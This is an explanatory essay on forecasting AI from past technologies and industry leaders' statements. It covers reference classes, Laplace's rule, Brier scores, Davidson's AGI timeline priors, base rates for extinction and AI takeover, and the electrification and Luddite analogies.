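# Forecasting AI from Past Technologies and from What Industry Leaders Say

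## What this kind of reasoning is

Many predictions about artificial intelligence draw on the history of earlier technologies and events, such as social media, the electrification of factories or the building of the atomic bomb, and on what the heads of AI companies say in public about what they expect, want and fear. Someone who combines the two takes a past case with a known outcome, adds the executives' account of their own situation, and predicts what AI companies will do next or how AI will change society. A past technology or event used this way is a *precedent*. An *analogy* is the argument that two cases alike in some respects will also be alike in another.

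### A specimen argument

Harris (2024), in *Tristan Harris on How AI Worsens Ills Caused by Social Media*, gave a nearly complete example. Harris worked at Google as a design ethicist and later co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design. He wrote that nobody has to wait to learn how generative AI will affect society, because the incentives of its makers already show the outcome, as those of the social media companies once did. With the addition of what AI executives said in 2026, the argument has four lines:

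1. Social media companies competed for people's attention, and the competition caused harm. (A precedent.)
2. The leaders of AI companies say that they cannot stop while their rivals continue. (A statement.)
3. Companies act on motives of this kind. (A theory of conduct.)
4. So AI companies will release AI before it is safe. (A forecast.)

No single author has put it in exactly these words, but each line has defenders, and each calls for a different sort of check.

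The claim about social media concerns the past, so historians and social scientists can test it. It has two parts, that the companies competed and that their competition did the damage, and the second is much harder to establish. Harris blames shorter attention spans, angrier politics and rising loneliness on a business model that rewarded time spent on the platform, but he cites no studies for the link.

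The claim about rivals is a heavily condensed report of what people have said. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal to the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one laboratory from slowing down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but rivals were only part of his reasoning. He also cited the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed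 this. Anthropic has also slowed down by itself. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that the company delayed pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next flagship. Six weeks is far short of stopping, so the premise still holds in a weaker form: the leaders say that they will not stop for good, and that a long slowdown on their own would do them too much harm.

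The theory of conduct does most of the work. Harris borrows it from the investor Charlie Munger: "Show me the incentive and I'll show you the outcome." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, holds a similar view, that emerging technologies bend toward money unless regulation changes what pays. The reporters at Axios gave the theory its best-known formal shape, the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two laboratories can each race or slow down, and that each ranks the results from best to worst as follows:

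- it races while the other slows down;
- both slow down;
- both race;
- it slows down while the other races.

Racing is then the better choice whatever the other laboratory does, so both race, although both would rather have slowed down together. This prediction depends on each laboratory preferring to race alone over a joint slowdown. If fear of losing control of its systems reversed that preference for each laboratory, each would have reason to slow down once it trusted the other to do the same, and a forecaster would have to ask about trust and inspection instead of greed.

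The argument also assumes that companies act on the motives their executives state, which many people doubt. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects some chief executives of warning about AI because regulation would shield them from new competitors. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), pointed to technology companies' long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Harris himself describes executives' professed openness to regulation as half-hearted or even in bad faith. Anyone who doubts executives when they talk about regulation but trusts them when they talk about competitive pressure needs a reason for treating the two differently.

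The conclusion is a forecast that nobody could score as it stands, because it has no date and no test for "safe." A checkable version might read: "By the end of 2027, at least one of the five largest AI developers will release a model that fails a safety test in the developer's own published policy." This claim is much narrower, and a person could doubt it while believing the original. The list is also missing the premise that AI companies resemble social media companies in the respects that produced the harm. Whether they do is disputed, and without that premise line 1 gives no support to line 4.

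### Why the conclusion is at best probable

The step from social media to AI is an *induction*, an inference from observed cases to an unobserved one. In a deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If all metals expand when heated and copper is a metal, then copper expands when heated. Induction can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Europeans had seen a great many swans, all of them white, but the conclusion that all swans are white was false, as Dutch sailors found when they saw black ones in Australia in 1697.

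More cases help, but each adds less than the one before. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much they help under idealised conditions. If *n* cases have all had the same outcome, and the observer began with no reason to favour any frequency over another, the probability that the next case will have that outcome is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One case gives 2/3, ten give 11/12, and no number of cases gives certainty. The formula assumes that the new case is of the same kind as the old ones, and people dispute whether this is true of AI. So a forecaster whose only precedent is social media can't simply assume even a 2/3 probability that AI will have the same outcome.

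The theory of conduct matters here because a single precedent can be strong evidence if the forecaster knows what caused its outcome and can show that the same cause is at work in the new case. An engineer may likewise trust a single test of a steel beam, because physics explains why beams of that kind bend as they do. In a talk that The Singju Post transcribed, Harris offers a general mechanism: a technology that confers power starts a race, and a race without coordination ends in tragedy. His example is social media. But a rule that broad covers many technologies, and the way to test it is to count how many of them fit.

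### Counting cases and scoring forecasts

A *reference class* is the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with a new one to count outcomes, and a *base rate* is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster places AI among twenty consumer technologies and finds that the makers of five released them despite knowing of a serious hazard. The base rate is then 5 in 20, or 25%. A different class can give a different figure even when the facts about AI are the same. People inside the industry disagree about which class to use. According to Axios, OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, which few people would put in the same class as Instagram.

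A *scenario* is a connected story of future events in which each step leads to the next. The specimen becomes a short one if someone fills in the middle: rivals keep racing, testing time shrinks, and a company ships a model with a dangerous flaw. A scenario need not come with a probability. In a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advise officials to treat AI forecasts as defence planners treat contingencies, preparing for those that are plausible and serious without first agreeing on the odds. (Language models drafted most of that report's text, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

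When a forecaster does give probabilities, two measures show how good those probabilities were. One is *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. But well-calibrated forecasts aren't always useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

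The *Brier score* also rewards the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better. For someone who twice says 80% and is right once:

- event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

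The average is 0.34. Someone who had said 50% both times would have scored 0.25, so here the confident forecaster did worse than a person who professed to know nothing. (Some organisers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure.)

In forecasting tournaments, many people put probabilities on the same questions, and the organisers score their forecasts with measures like this one. A *superforecaster* is someone with a proven record of accuracy in such tournaments. Nobody has a comparable record on the largest question about AI, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

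That question is when developers will build *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. OpenAI defines it as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, while other definitions require AI to pursue goals independently or be able to do original science. The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not expect the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same event, until 2116.

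### Other ways to forecast AI

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) divides forecasting techniques into statistical ones, based on data, and judgmental ones, based on people's opinions. Scenario analysis supplements both. Reasoning from past technologies and executives' statements is judgmental, and it usually ends in a scenario. It has four main alternatives, whose track records differ a good deal.

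- Extrapolating a measured trend means extending a line through past data, as the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did when they plotted the ratings of chess programs from 1965 onward and correctly predicted that a machine would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997.
- An expert survey puts the same questions to many researchers and reports the spread of their answers.
- A tournament collects probabilities on precisely worded questions and scores them once the results are in.
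- A model of inputs estimates how much computing power AGI would require and projects when developers will have it, as the researcher Ajeya Cotra did in 2020 with the human brain as her yardstick.

This kind of reasoning overlaps with others, such as surveys of researchers. A researcher who fills in a survey has presumably read what the chief executives say, and may well have the history of some earlier technology in mind.

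### Why people reason this way, and who does

The most obvious reason to forecast AGI from past technologies is that there is no past case of AGI to study. Axios reported that after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke openly of AGI's arrival. Even if they are right, nobody has yet seen what happens in the decades after such a system appears, so people look to other technologies. Sarma and colleagues state that AGI is unprecedented and that historical analogies therefore have limited value. A chapter later, they use the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption, to show how long a technology's effects can take to follow its invention. They warn that software may spread much faster. Still, it is hard to think about AGI's long-term effects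 without some such case.

The other reason is that the companies know things outsiders don't. They see their models months before the public does, and Sarma and colleagues consider them best placed to track how much of AI research AI itself now performs. An executive's remark may be the only public sign of such knowledge. Fisher and Severini say that political leaders defer to the industry partly because they could not regulate it without its cooperation and partly because most people understand the technology poorly. They think this deference goes too far. In their view, the dispute over whether AI will transform society depends mostly on beliefs about how technology changes over time, and engineers have no special authority on that subject.

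Campaigners use the method to argue for regulation. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns for limits on the technology, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI firms, like social media companies before them, are building too fast for governments to react and lobbying to keep governments slow to respond (transcript on openparliament.ca). Policy analysts take different lessons from the same precedent. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, argued for external audits of AI, drawing on his years at Twitter, where outside researchers had access to data only as long as the company allowed it. Schneier, in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, predicted from the platforms' dependence on advertising that there would be pressure to slip advertisements into chatbots' answers.

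The investor Andreessen judges executives' warnings by the executives' motives. Journalists do this too, sometimes reaching the opposite conclusion. In late November 2026 the leaders of several laboratories called for regulation within hours of one another, and the Axios report reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) ended by suggesting that perhaps the public should believe them. Government officials apply the theory of conduct to whole countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not, Axios reported.

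The executives argue in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, and cited as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. Other forecasters quote that warning as evidence of what AI companies will do, though it is itself a forecast by the head of one of those companies.

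## Choosing the precedents

To estimate a probability from history, a forecaster names the outcome, defines a class of past cases, lists every case in the class (including those in which the outcome never occurred), counts how many had the outcome, and converts the count into a probability. The arithmetic is easy, and most disagreements start with how the class is defined.

### From a question to a number

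Consider whether the United States will ban the public release of any AI model by the end of 2036. To name the outcome, a forecaster must first settle what would count, for instance whether a licensing rule is a ban. One forecaster then places AI among digital products that reached a mass market, finds eight of them, and finds that the government banned none. Another places AI among technologies that scientists had warned could kill large numbers of people, finds ten, and finds bans on three. (All these counts are imaginary.)

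The raw shares are 0% and 30%, but eight cases are too few to show that a ban is impossible. The general form of Laplace's rule avoids a 0% estimate. If *s* of *n* cases had the outcome, the probability for the next case is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the share after adding two imaginary cases, one with the outcome and one without.

- digital products: (0 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 10%
- dangerous technologies: (3 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 33%

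Both forecasters have counted correctly. AI belongs to both classes, because it is a digital product and scientists have warned that it could kill large numbers of people, and the counts don't show which class to use. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. John Venn described it in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That advice is hard to follow here because the class that would suit AI better, "digital products that scientists had warned could kill large numbers of people", might have no members. Averaging the two answers gives about 22%, but equal weights assume that both classes are equally relevant, and that assumption needs a defense.

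The choice of formula also matters when cases are few. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, adds half a case of each kind instead of a whole one. This lowers the second forecaster's estimate only from 33% to 32%, but the first's from 10% to 5.6%. When an outcome has never occurred, much of the estimate comes from what the forecaster assumed before counting.

### A base rate for something that has never happened

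Forecasters who take the *outside view* set aside the details of a case and ask how similar cases went. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist wanted to see concrete outside-view models from people who think AI might come soon. The most elaborate model of this kind is in Davidson's (2021) *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Davidson defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard each year only how many researchers and how much computing power the field had, and that AGI had not arrived. He asked what probability that person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

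If each year of research counts as a trial, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI after 64 failures at 1/66 in the next year and about 20% over the following 16 years. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure would rise to 99%. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, his summary of the work, Davidson compared using the rule to guessing that a building finished a month ago will stand for about another month, when knowing how long buildings usually last would allow a better estimate.

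His remedy was to replace the 50% with a much smaller chance of success in the first year, and to choose it by looking at reference classes. Suppose that this first-year chance is 1/*N*, that *n* years have since passed without success, and that the forecaster otherwise follows Laplace. The probability of success within the next *m* years is then

*m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, this gives 16/379, or 4.2%. The result depends almost entirely on *N*, which Davidson based on four classes.

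| Reference class | Evidence he used | First-year chance of AGI | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes, with a median of 75 years to completion | Above 1/3000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic view | Most |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Two cases, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | Below 1/130 | Some |
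| Other ambitious technologies under development in 2020 | A limit on how many breakthroughs one can plausibly expect in a decade | Below 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | The rate at which mathematicians settle open ones | About 1/170 | Least |

He chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. The result rose to 8% when he counted researchers instead of years, and to 15% when he counted computing power, because both were growing fast. He then took a weighted average of these versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and reached a final estimate of 8% by 2036, within a range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. He set the weights by intuition and described all four arguments from reference classes as fairly weak.

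Those choices have less effect on how much past failure should lower the forecast. On Davidson's model, 64 years of failure to build AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. This drop is too small to support the argument, which people sometimes make, that AGI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long and failed. Anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have another reason, such as a belief that AGI was always going to take centuries, or a low opinion of current systems.

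Critics objected to both the model and the idea of summing it up in one number. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an illustrated guide to the framework, denied that a "first trial" for AGI makes any sense and called the result "useless". Davidson argued that the picture of independent trials need not be literally true. He compared it with models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades the two kinds of model agreed to within a factor of two. A harder problem, raised by academic reviewers of the report, is that a single probability can't distinguish a coin known to be fair from a coin about which nobody knows anything, and the evidence on AGI is much more like the second coin. One reviewer also warned that models this simple do worst at estimating the chance of an unusually early arrival,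 which was what Davidson wanted to know.

Nobody can score Davidson's 8% forecast before the end of 2036 unless AGI comes first. Its Brier score will be about 0.85 if AGI arrives by then and about 0.006 if it doesn't. The talk of AGI's arrival at OpenAI in September 2026 doesn't settle the matter, because Davidson's definition is stricter than OpenAI's. His formula ignores the quality of current AI systems, a weakness he pointed out himself and one that has become clearer since 2021. Adding five more years without AGI lowers the formula's probability by 2036 from 4.2% to 2.9%, even though AI systems improved enormously in that time. Davidson made this omission on purpose, so that readers could adjust for it afterwards. In a later discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a participant with some inside knowledge of the funder recalled the report as implying significantly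 longer timelines than Ajeya Cotra's brain-based model, whose median was about 30 years. The report is now more useful for showing which assumptions affect the estimate than for the estimate itself.

### Missing cases and movable classes

All eleven technologies behind Davidson's 75-year figure were successes, which he knew and tried to allow for in his conservative estimate. His reviewers suggested further classes, including one of extremely hard ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. People pursued some of these for centuries, but a list of successful technologies excludes them.

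Technologies that people could have had but held back from are also easy to forget, since they leave behind no industry and few users. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected such cases, including geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. A single good example refutes the absolute claim that no one can hold back a technology that promises money or power. But the collection can't show how often resistance works, because AI Impacts chose the cases because people resisted the technology. Estimating that rate would require listing all the technologies that offered similar temptations and counting how many were held back and how many weren't.

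Forecasters can also make the mistake of changing AI's class after they know the outcome. Suppose the first forecaster above predicts no ban on AI models, because governments don't ban digital products, and then a government bans one. The forecaster could reply that AI was really a weapon all along. But a forecaster who can reclassify AI this way can explain any outcome, so the original forecast didn't rule anything out. Forecasters can avoid this by writing down the class, the rule for membership and the definition of the outcome before looking at how the cases turned out.

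### Twenty-six alarms

Writing the procedure down does not solve everything, as a dispute about climate change shows. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong wanted to predict the outcome of the "alarm" over global warming. They asked experts with different viewpoints for similar episodes and kept the 26 that met three conditions: the alarm rested on forecasts of human catastrophe caused by human effects on the environment; scientists, politicians and the media endorsed it; and people called for strong action. They then coded the features of each case and used a mechanical rule, fixed in advance, to make the forecast.

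In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman liked the procedure and checked it against two cases he knew, radon gas in homes and cancer from electrical wiring. Green and Armstrong had coded the accuracy of the radon warnings as −1, meaning that the effect was the opposite of what the warnings predicted. Taken literally, this code means that radon saves lives, whereas the usual estimate is that it causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. For wiring, Gelman thought the consensus was no effect, which should have been coded as 0. Green and Armstrong had also coded the policy on radon as harmful, while he saw a trade-off between money and lives that one could judge either way.

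One of Gelman's readers noticed that none of the 26 warnings had been coded "accurate". Under Laplace's rule, the chance that the next such warning is accurate would be 1/28, or 3.6%. Recoding radon alone as accurate, as another reader proposed, would raise it to 2/28, or 7.1%, so a single disputed entry doubles the estimate. Other readers objected to the scales and scope of the coding. Only one of the four values for government policy (harmful, ineffective, uncertain and effective) was favourable. For Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring*, Green and Armstrong had considered only the ban on the pesticide DDT and left out the wider change in attitudes that followed.

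The mechanical rule could not correct any of this, because it applied only after people had selected and coded the cases. The experts' instructions, which called for past "alarm", may also have biased the selection. People rarely call a warning an alarm, and even more rarely a panic, once it has proved right. Anyone who looks for lessons about AI in past "technology panics" will have the same problem.

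Gelman also had doubts about scale. Radon and wiring threatened limited numbers of people, and he thought that equating them with melting ice caps and flooded cities trivialised the larger risk. He did not rule out the comparison if the forecaster explicitly modelled the step from small risks to large ones, which Green and Armstrong had not done.

### Which stretch of history, and what shape

A forecaster also has to choose where the record starts. With a first-year chance of 1/100, Davidson's calendar model gives AGI by 2036 a probability of 12% if serious attempts began in 2000 and 8.9% if they began in 1956. The probability falls to 0.22% if the record starts in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then. But that calculation counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year in the computer age. When Davidson weighted each year by population,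 economic growth or technological progress, the 5000 BC start gave between 4% and 5%. A longer record therefore isn't automatically better evidence, because the forecaster has to decide how much a distant year should count.

Relying on one striking trend can mislead even more. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams saw that coal output kept doubling, and he took its growth rate as a measure of overall technological progress. He later applied the same law of growth to human thought. Fisher and Severini recount that in 1909 he predicted progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He had picked a single fuel during its steepest expansion and assumed that everything else grew with it and that the expansion would continue.

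Fisher and Severini divide writers on AI into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to remake society, and sceptics. They trace much of the disagreement to how long a stretch of history each side studies and what shape it sees there. The inventor Ray Kurzweil starts his history at the Big Bang. He grants that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but he believes that each new technology starts a steeper curve than the last, so that progress as a whole accelerates towards a break in the 2040s. The forecaster Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of Kurzweil's data, thinks that progress as a whole also follows an S-curve and that we are somewhere near its middle.

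It's hard to tell from early data whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve, because the two look almost exactly alike until growth nears its ceiling. Small errors in the early figures also produce large errors in the estimated height of that ceiling. Modis himself underestimated a ceiling. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

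Mainstream economists tend to study shorter periods. Daron Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years and found them far smaller than the transformationalists expect. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of research has halved roughly every 13 years, so each new idea takes more effort than the last. Fisher and Severini simplify these positions into a comparison of how fast innovations and bottlenecks multiply. Growth accelerates if innovations multiply faster, stalls if bottlenecks do, and stays roughly steady if the two keep pace.

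They conclude that no scientific test can settle such questions. This seems right for a curve that begins at the Big Bang but too strong for shorter ones, because Modis made a numerical prediction from his curve and it turned out wrong. Fisher and Severini interpreted the arguments of prominent writers, so their study doesn't show how many AI researchers hold either view of history. It does give forecasters good reason to state which period and curve they have assumed, and to test how the forecast changes under another choice.

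### Where counting works

Reference classes have proved useful in fields with many finished cases. The best-known work is by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects. In 2002 he and two colleagues published a comparison of the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten had cost more than planned, with an average overrun of 45% for railways and 20% for roads. Planners who budget from the details of their own project tend to leave out delays they can't foresee, but the records of earlier projects include such delays. Under 2004 guidance for the British Department for Transport, which was based on such records, rail planners were to add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

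The Good Judgment Project tested a looser version of the idea. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the project, which recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Some volunteers received less than an hour of training, which included looking for *comparison classes*, the project's name for reference classes. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers, and the gain held up from year to year. The training also covered other techniques, so the gain can't be attributed to comparison classes alone.

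Both results come from favourable conditions. Railways are much alike, everyone measures overruns in money, and new projects finish every year. Most of the tournament's questions resolved within months, so forecasters learned quickly whether a reference class had misled them. A forecaster of AGI has none of these advantages. The evidence from transport and geopolitics supports starting from a base rate, but it doesn't show how accurate a base rate for AGI will be.

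### The objection that AI belongs to no class

Some people argue that AI is so unlike anything before it that no reference class applies. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Freitas-Groff accepts that AGI more capable than humans would in a real sense be unprecedented, but thinks it still fits loosely into several classes. He collected dozens of possible base rates for two outcomes: human extinction, and AI taking control of the resources now available to people.

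The classes gave very different answers. Freitas-Groff's estimates of the share of other species that die out when a much more capable species appears, as humans did, ran from 0 to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.7%. Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and engineered pandemics, gave at most 0.056%. Past inventions that had seemed threatening gave 0.6% to 6.3%, but this range comes almost entirely from the formula, because no invention has ever caused human extinction and nobody would have survived to record it if one had. After combining the classes in various ways, he reached starting probabilities for extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

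Critics call this "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it and the argument makes no progress. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. For instance, much of the case for a high risk of extinction depends on treating AI as a new species. This helps because people can then argue about whether an AI system resembles a species in the ways that matter. But the highest answer is more than 1,600 times the lowest, so the exercise hardly amounts to a forecast.

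Saying that AI belongs to no class doesn't remove the need for a starting point, either. Someone who rejects every precedent but still calls an outcome likely is usually relying on intuition, which others can't inspect.

The objection is strong when the question is about the long-run effects of AGI, since the closest candidates for a precedent are a couple of economic revolutions and the rise of a species. It has very little force against forecasts of how AI companies will behave, because there are thousands of earlier firms that also had investors, rivals, regulators and published promises. A forecaster who wants to know whether an AI company will delay a profitable product over a safety concern can count how often drug makers, carmakers and airlines did so in a similar position. The count can include companies that nobody remembers because they delayed and nothing went wrong.

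## Carrying a lesson from a past technology over to AI

When a forecaster has too few precedents to estimate how often an outcome occurs, the forecast depends on an argument that whatever produced the outcome in the old case will produce it again in the new one. Philosophers of science have studied the conditions such arguments must meet, and these conditions are useful for checking comparisons between AI and electricity, social media or the atomic bomb.

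### The parts of an analogy

Philosophers call the familiar case the *source* and the new one the *target*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sorts what people know about the two under four headings, using terms that go back largely to the economist John Maynard Keynes. With electrification as the source and AI as the target, the headings might read:

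- *positive analogy*, the known likenesses: both technologies have uses in most industries;
- *negative analogy*, the known differences: electricity needed new wiring and motors, while AI runs largely on computers and networks that already exist;
- *neutral analogy*, features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target: the gains from electricity eventually reached most households;
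- *hypothetical analogy*, the neutral feature that the forecaster wants to predict: factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, so firms may take decades to reorganise around AI.

More likenesses don't always make the argument stronger, because some count against the conclusion. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that each likeness added some probability unless it was known to be irrelevant, but a relevant likeness can also lower the probability. For example, scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica but probably less suitable for life.

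In 1966 the philosopher Mary Hesse required that an analogy's known similarities be causally linked to the outcome in the source. She also rejected any analogy whose target was known to lack something essential to that link. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, which is conserved as it flows. On Hesse's view, the analogy failed once they learned that heat is not conserved.

Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks that Hesse was on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points. Bartha also objects that a difference is only essential relative to a particular conclusion. His own account requires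 a clear connection in the source between the likenesses and the outcome, and no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the target. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* builds on a similar intuition, that an analogy is sound if the two cases differ only in ways that don't affect the outcome.

The philosopher John Norton argues that facts about the particular subject justify an analogy and that no general rule can. Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal logic of analogy. A forecaster can still ask whether the cause of the old outcome also operates in the new case. Answering that requires evidence that the supposed cause did produce the old outcome, and that it is present in the new case with nothing to cancel its effect.

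Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* predicts that opposition to AI will fail as the Luddites did. The Luddites were bands of mostly skilled English textile workers who smashed the machines that threatened their trade in the 1810s. The article attributes their defeat to three things: active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands in an industry of up to a million people, far more people gained from cheap cloth than lost by it, and the losers had little say in Parliament. Yet it also points out that the lawyers, doctors, writers and accountants whom AI now threatens form a much larger share of the population and have great influence over politics and the media. The article's explanation for the Luddites' defeat may therefore not carry over to opponents of AI. The forecast might still be right, since most people would welcome cheaper legal advice, but that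 reason is based on AI itself rather than on what happened to the Luddites.

*A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes how British real wages stagnated in the early decades of industrialisation while output per worker rose, and caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Following the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, Kishtainy attributes the stagnation to machines taking over workers' tasks, and the recovery to technology creating new tasks that people did better than machines. This precedent, often cited to reassure people about wages, is reassuring about AI only if AI also creates such tasks. Executives who forecast mass job losses implicitly doubt that it will.

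Even a sound analogy may show only that an idea deserves investigation. Charles Darwin wrote that the analogy with animal breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he went on to test it against a large number of facts. Benjamin Franklin ended his list of similarities between lightning and electricity by calling for an experiment. AI forecasters can't run their experiment in advance, so they have to look for early signs that the cause of the past technology's effects is also at work in AI.

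### Electrification and the wait for productivity

The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity took a long time to change American industry. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of work by the economic historian Paul David, only 3% of homes had electric light in 1899, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Factory electrification didn't pass the halfway mark until about forty years after the start of the electrical age.

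David's explanation is the layout of factories. A single steam engine drove every machine in a mill through shafts and belts, so owners built mills with several floors and crowded the machines around the shafts. Many early adopters of electricity just replaced the steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came with *unit drive*, in which each machine has its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But owners had little reason to abandon old mills that were still sound, and engineers needed years to learn how to design the new factories.

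In the 1920s, productivity growth in American manufacturing accelerated by about five percentage points. David found that it tended to accelerate more in industries that had installed more electric motors, and he attributed about half of the overall acceleration to them. Much else changed in that decade, so this correlation doesn't prove that the motors caused the acceleration. Together with the engineering history, though, it makes factory reorganisation a credible cause of both the delay and the eventual gains.

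The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew on this history in *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely read 2025 essay, to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from getting people and organisations to adopt them. Methods can improve every month while adoption remains slow. A hospital that buys software for reading scans still has to decide who checks the results, who is liable for a missed tumour and what its radiologists should do with the time they save. This is the same kind of cause that David identified, and it clearly applies to AI.

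Whether it will operate for as long is much less clear. AI arrives as software and needs no new wiring, but for David wiring was only part of the delay. The more important difference is who does the reorganising. Human engineers and managers redesigned the factories, and electricity could not help them think. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that earlier machines replaced physical labour and left the thinking to people. If AI systems can rewrite a company's software, plan its new workflow and train its staff, they will speed up the step that was slow in the 1900s. This is the best reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did.

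*Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the investment firm Citadel Securities, which grants that AI may speed up its own development but denies that its deployment must therefore speed up too. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, likewise describes adoption as moving at a human pace. An AI system can draft a new procedure in minutes, but it can't make a regulator approve it or a customer trust it. Kishtainy adds that much of the economy is physical, so an AI that took over completely would have to learn to cut hair and soothe toddlers.

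The disagreement therefore depends on how much of the delay is spent working out what to do and how much is spent getting permission, trust and equipment. AI can greatly shorten the time spent working out what to do. It can do less about the rest unless new firms, which have no old structure to dismantle, take customers from the slow ones. Something similar happened with electricity, when fast-growing industries that were building new plants anyway adopted unit drive early. A rapid rise in the market share of companies built around AI would suggest that the forty-year lag is a poor guide.

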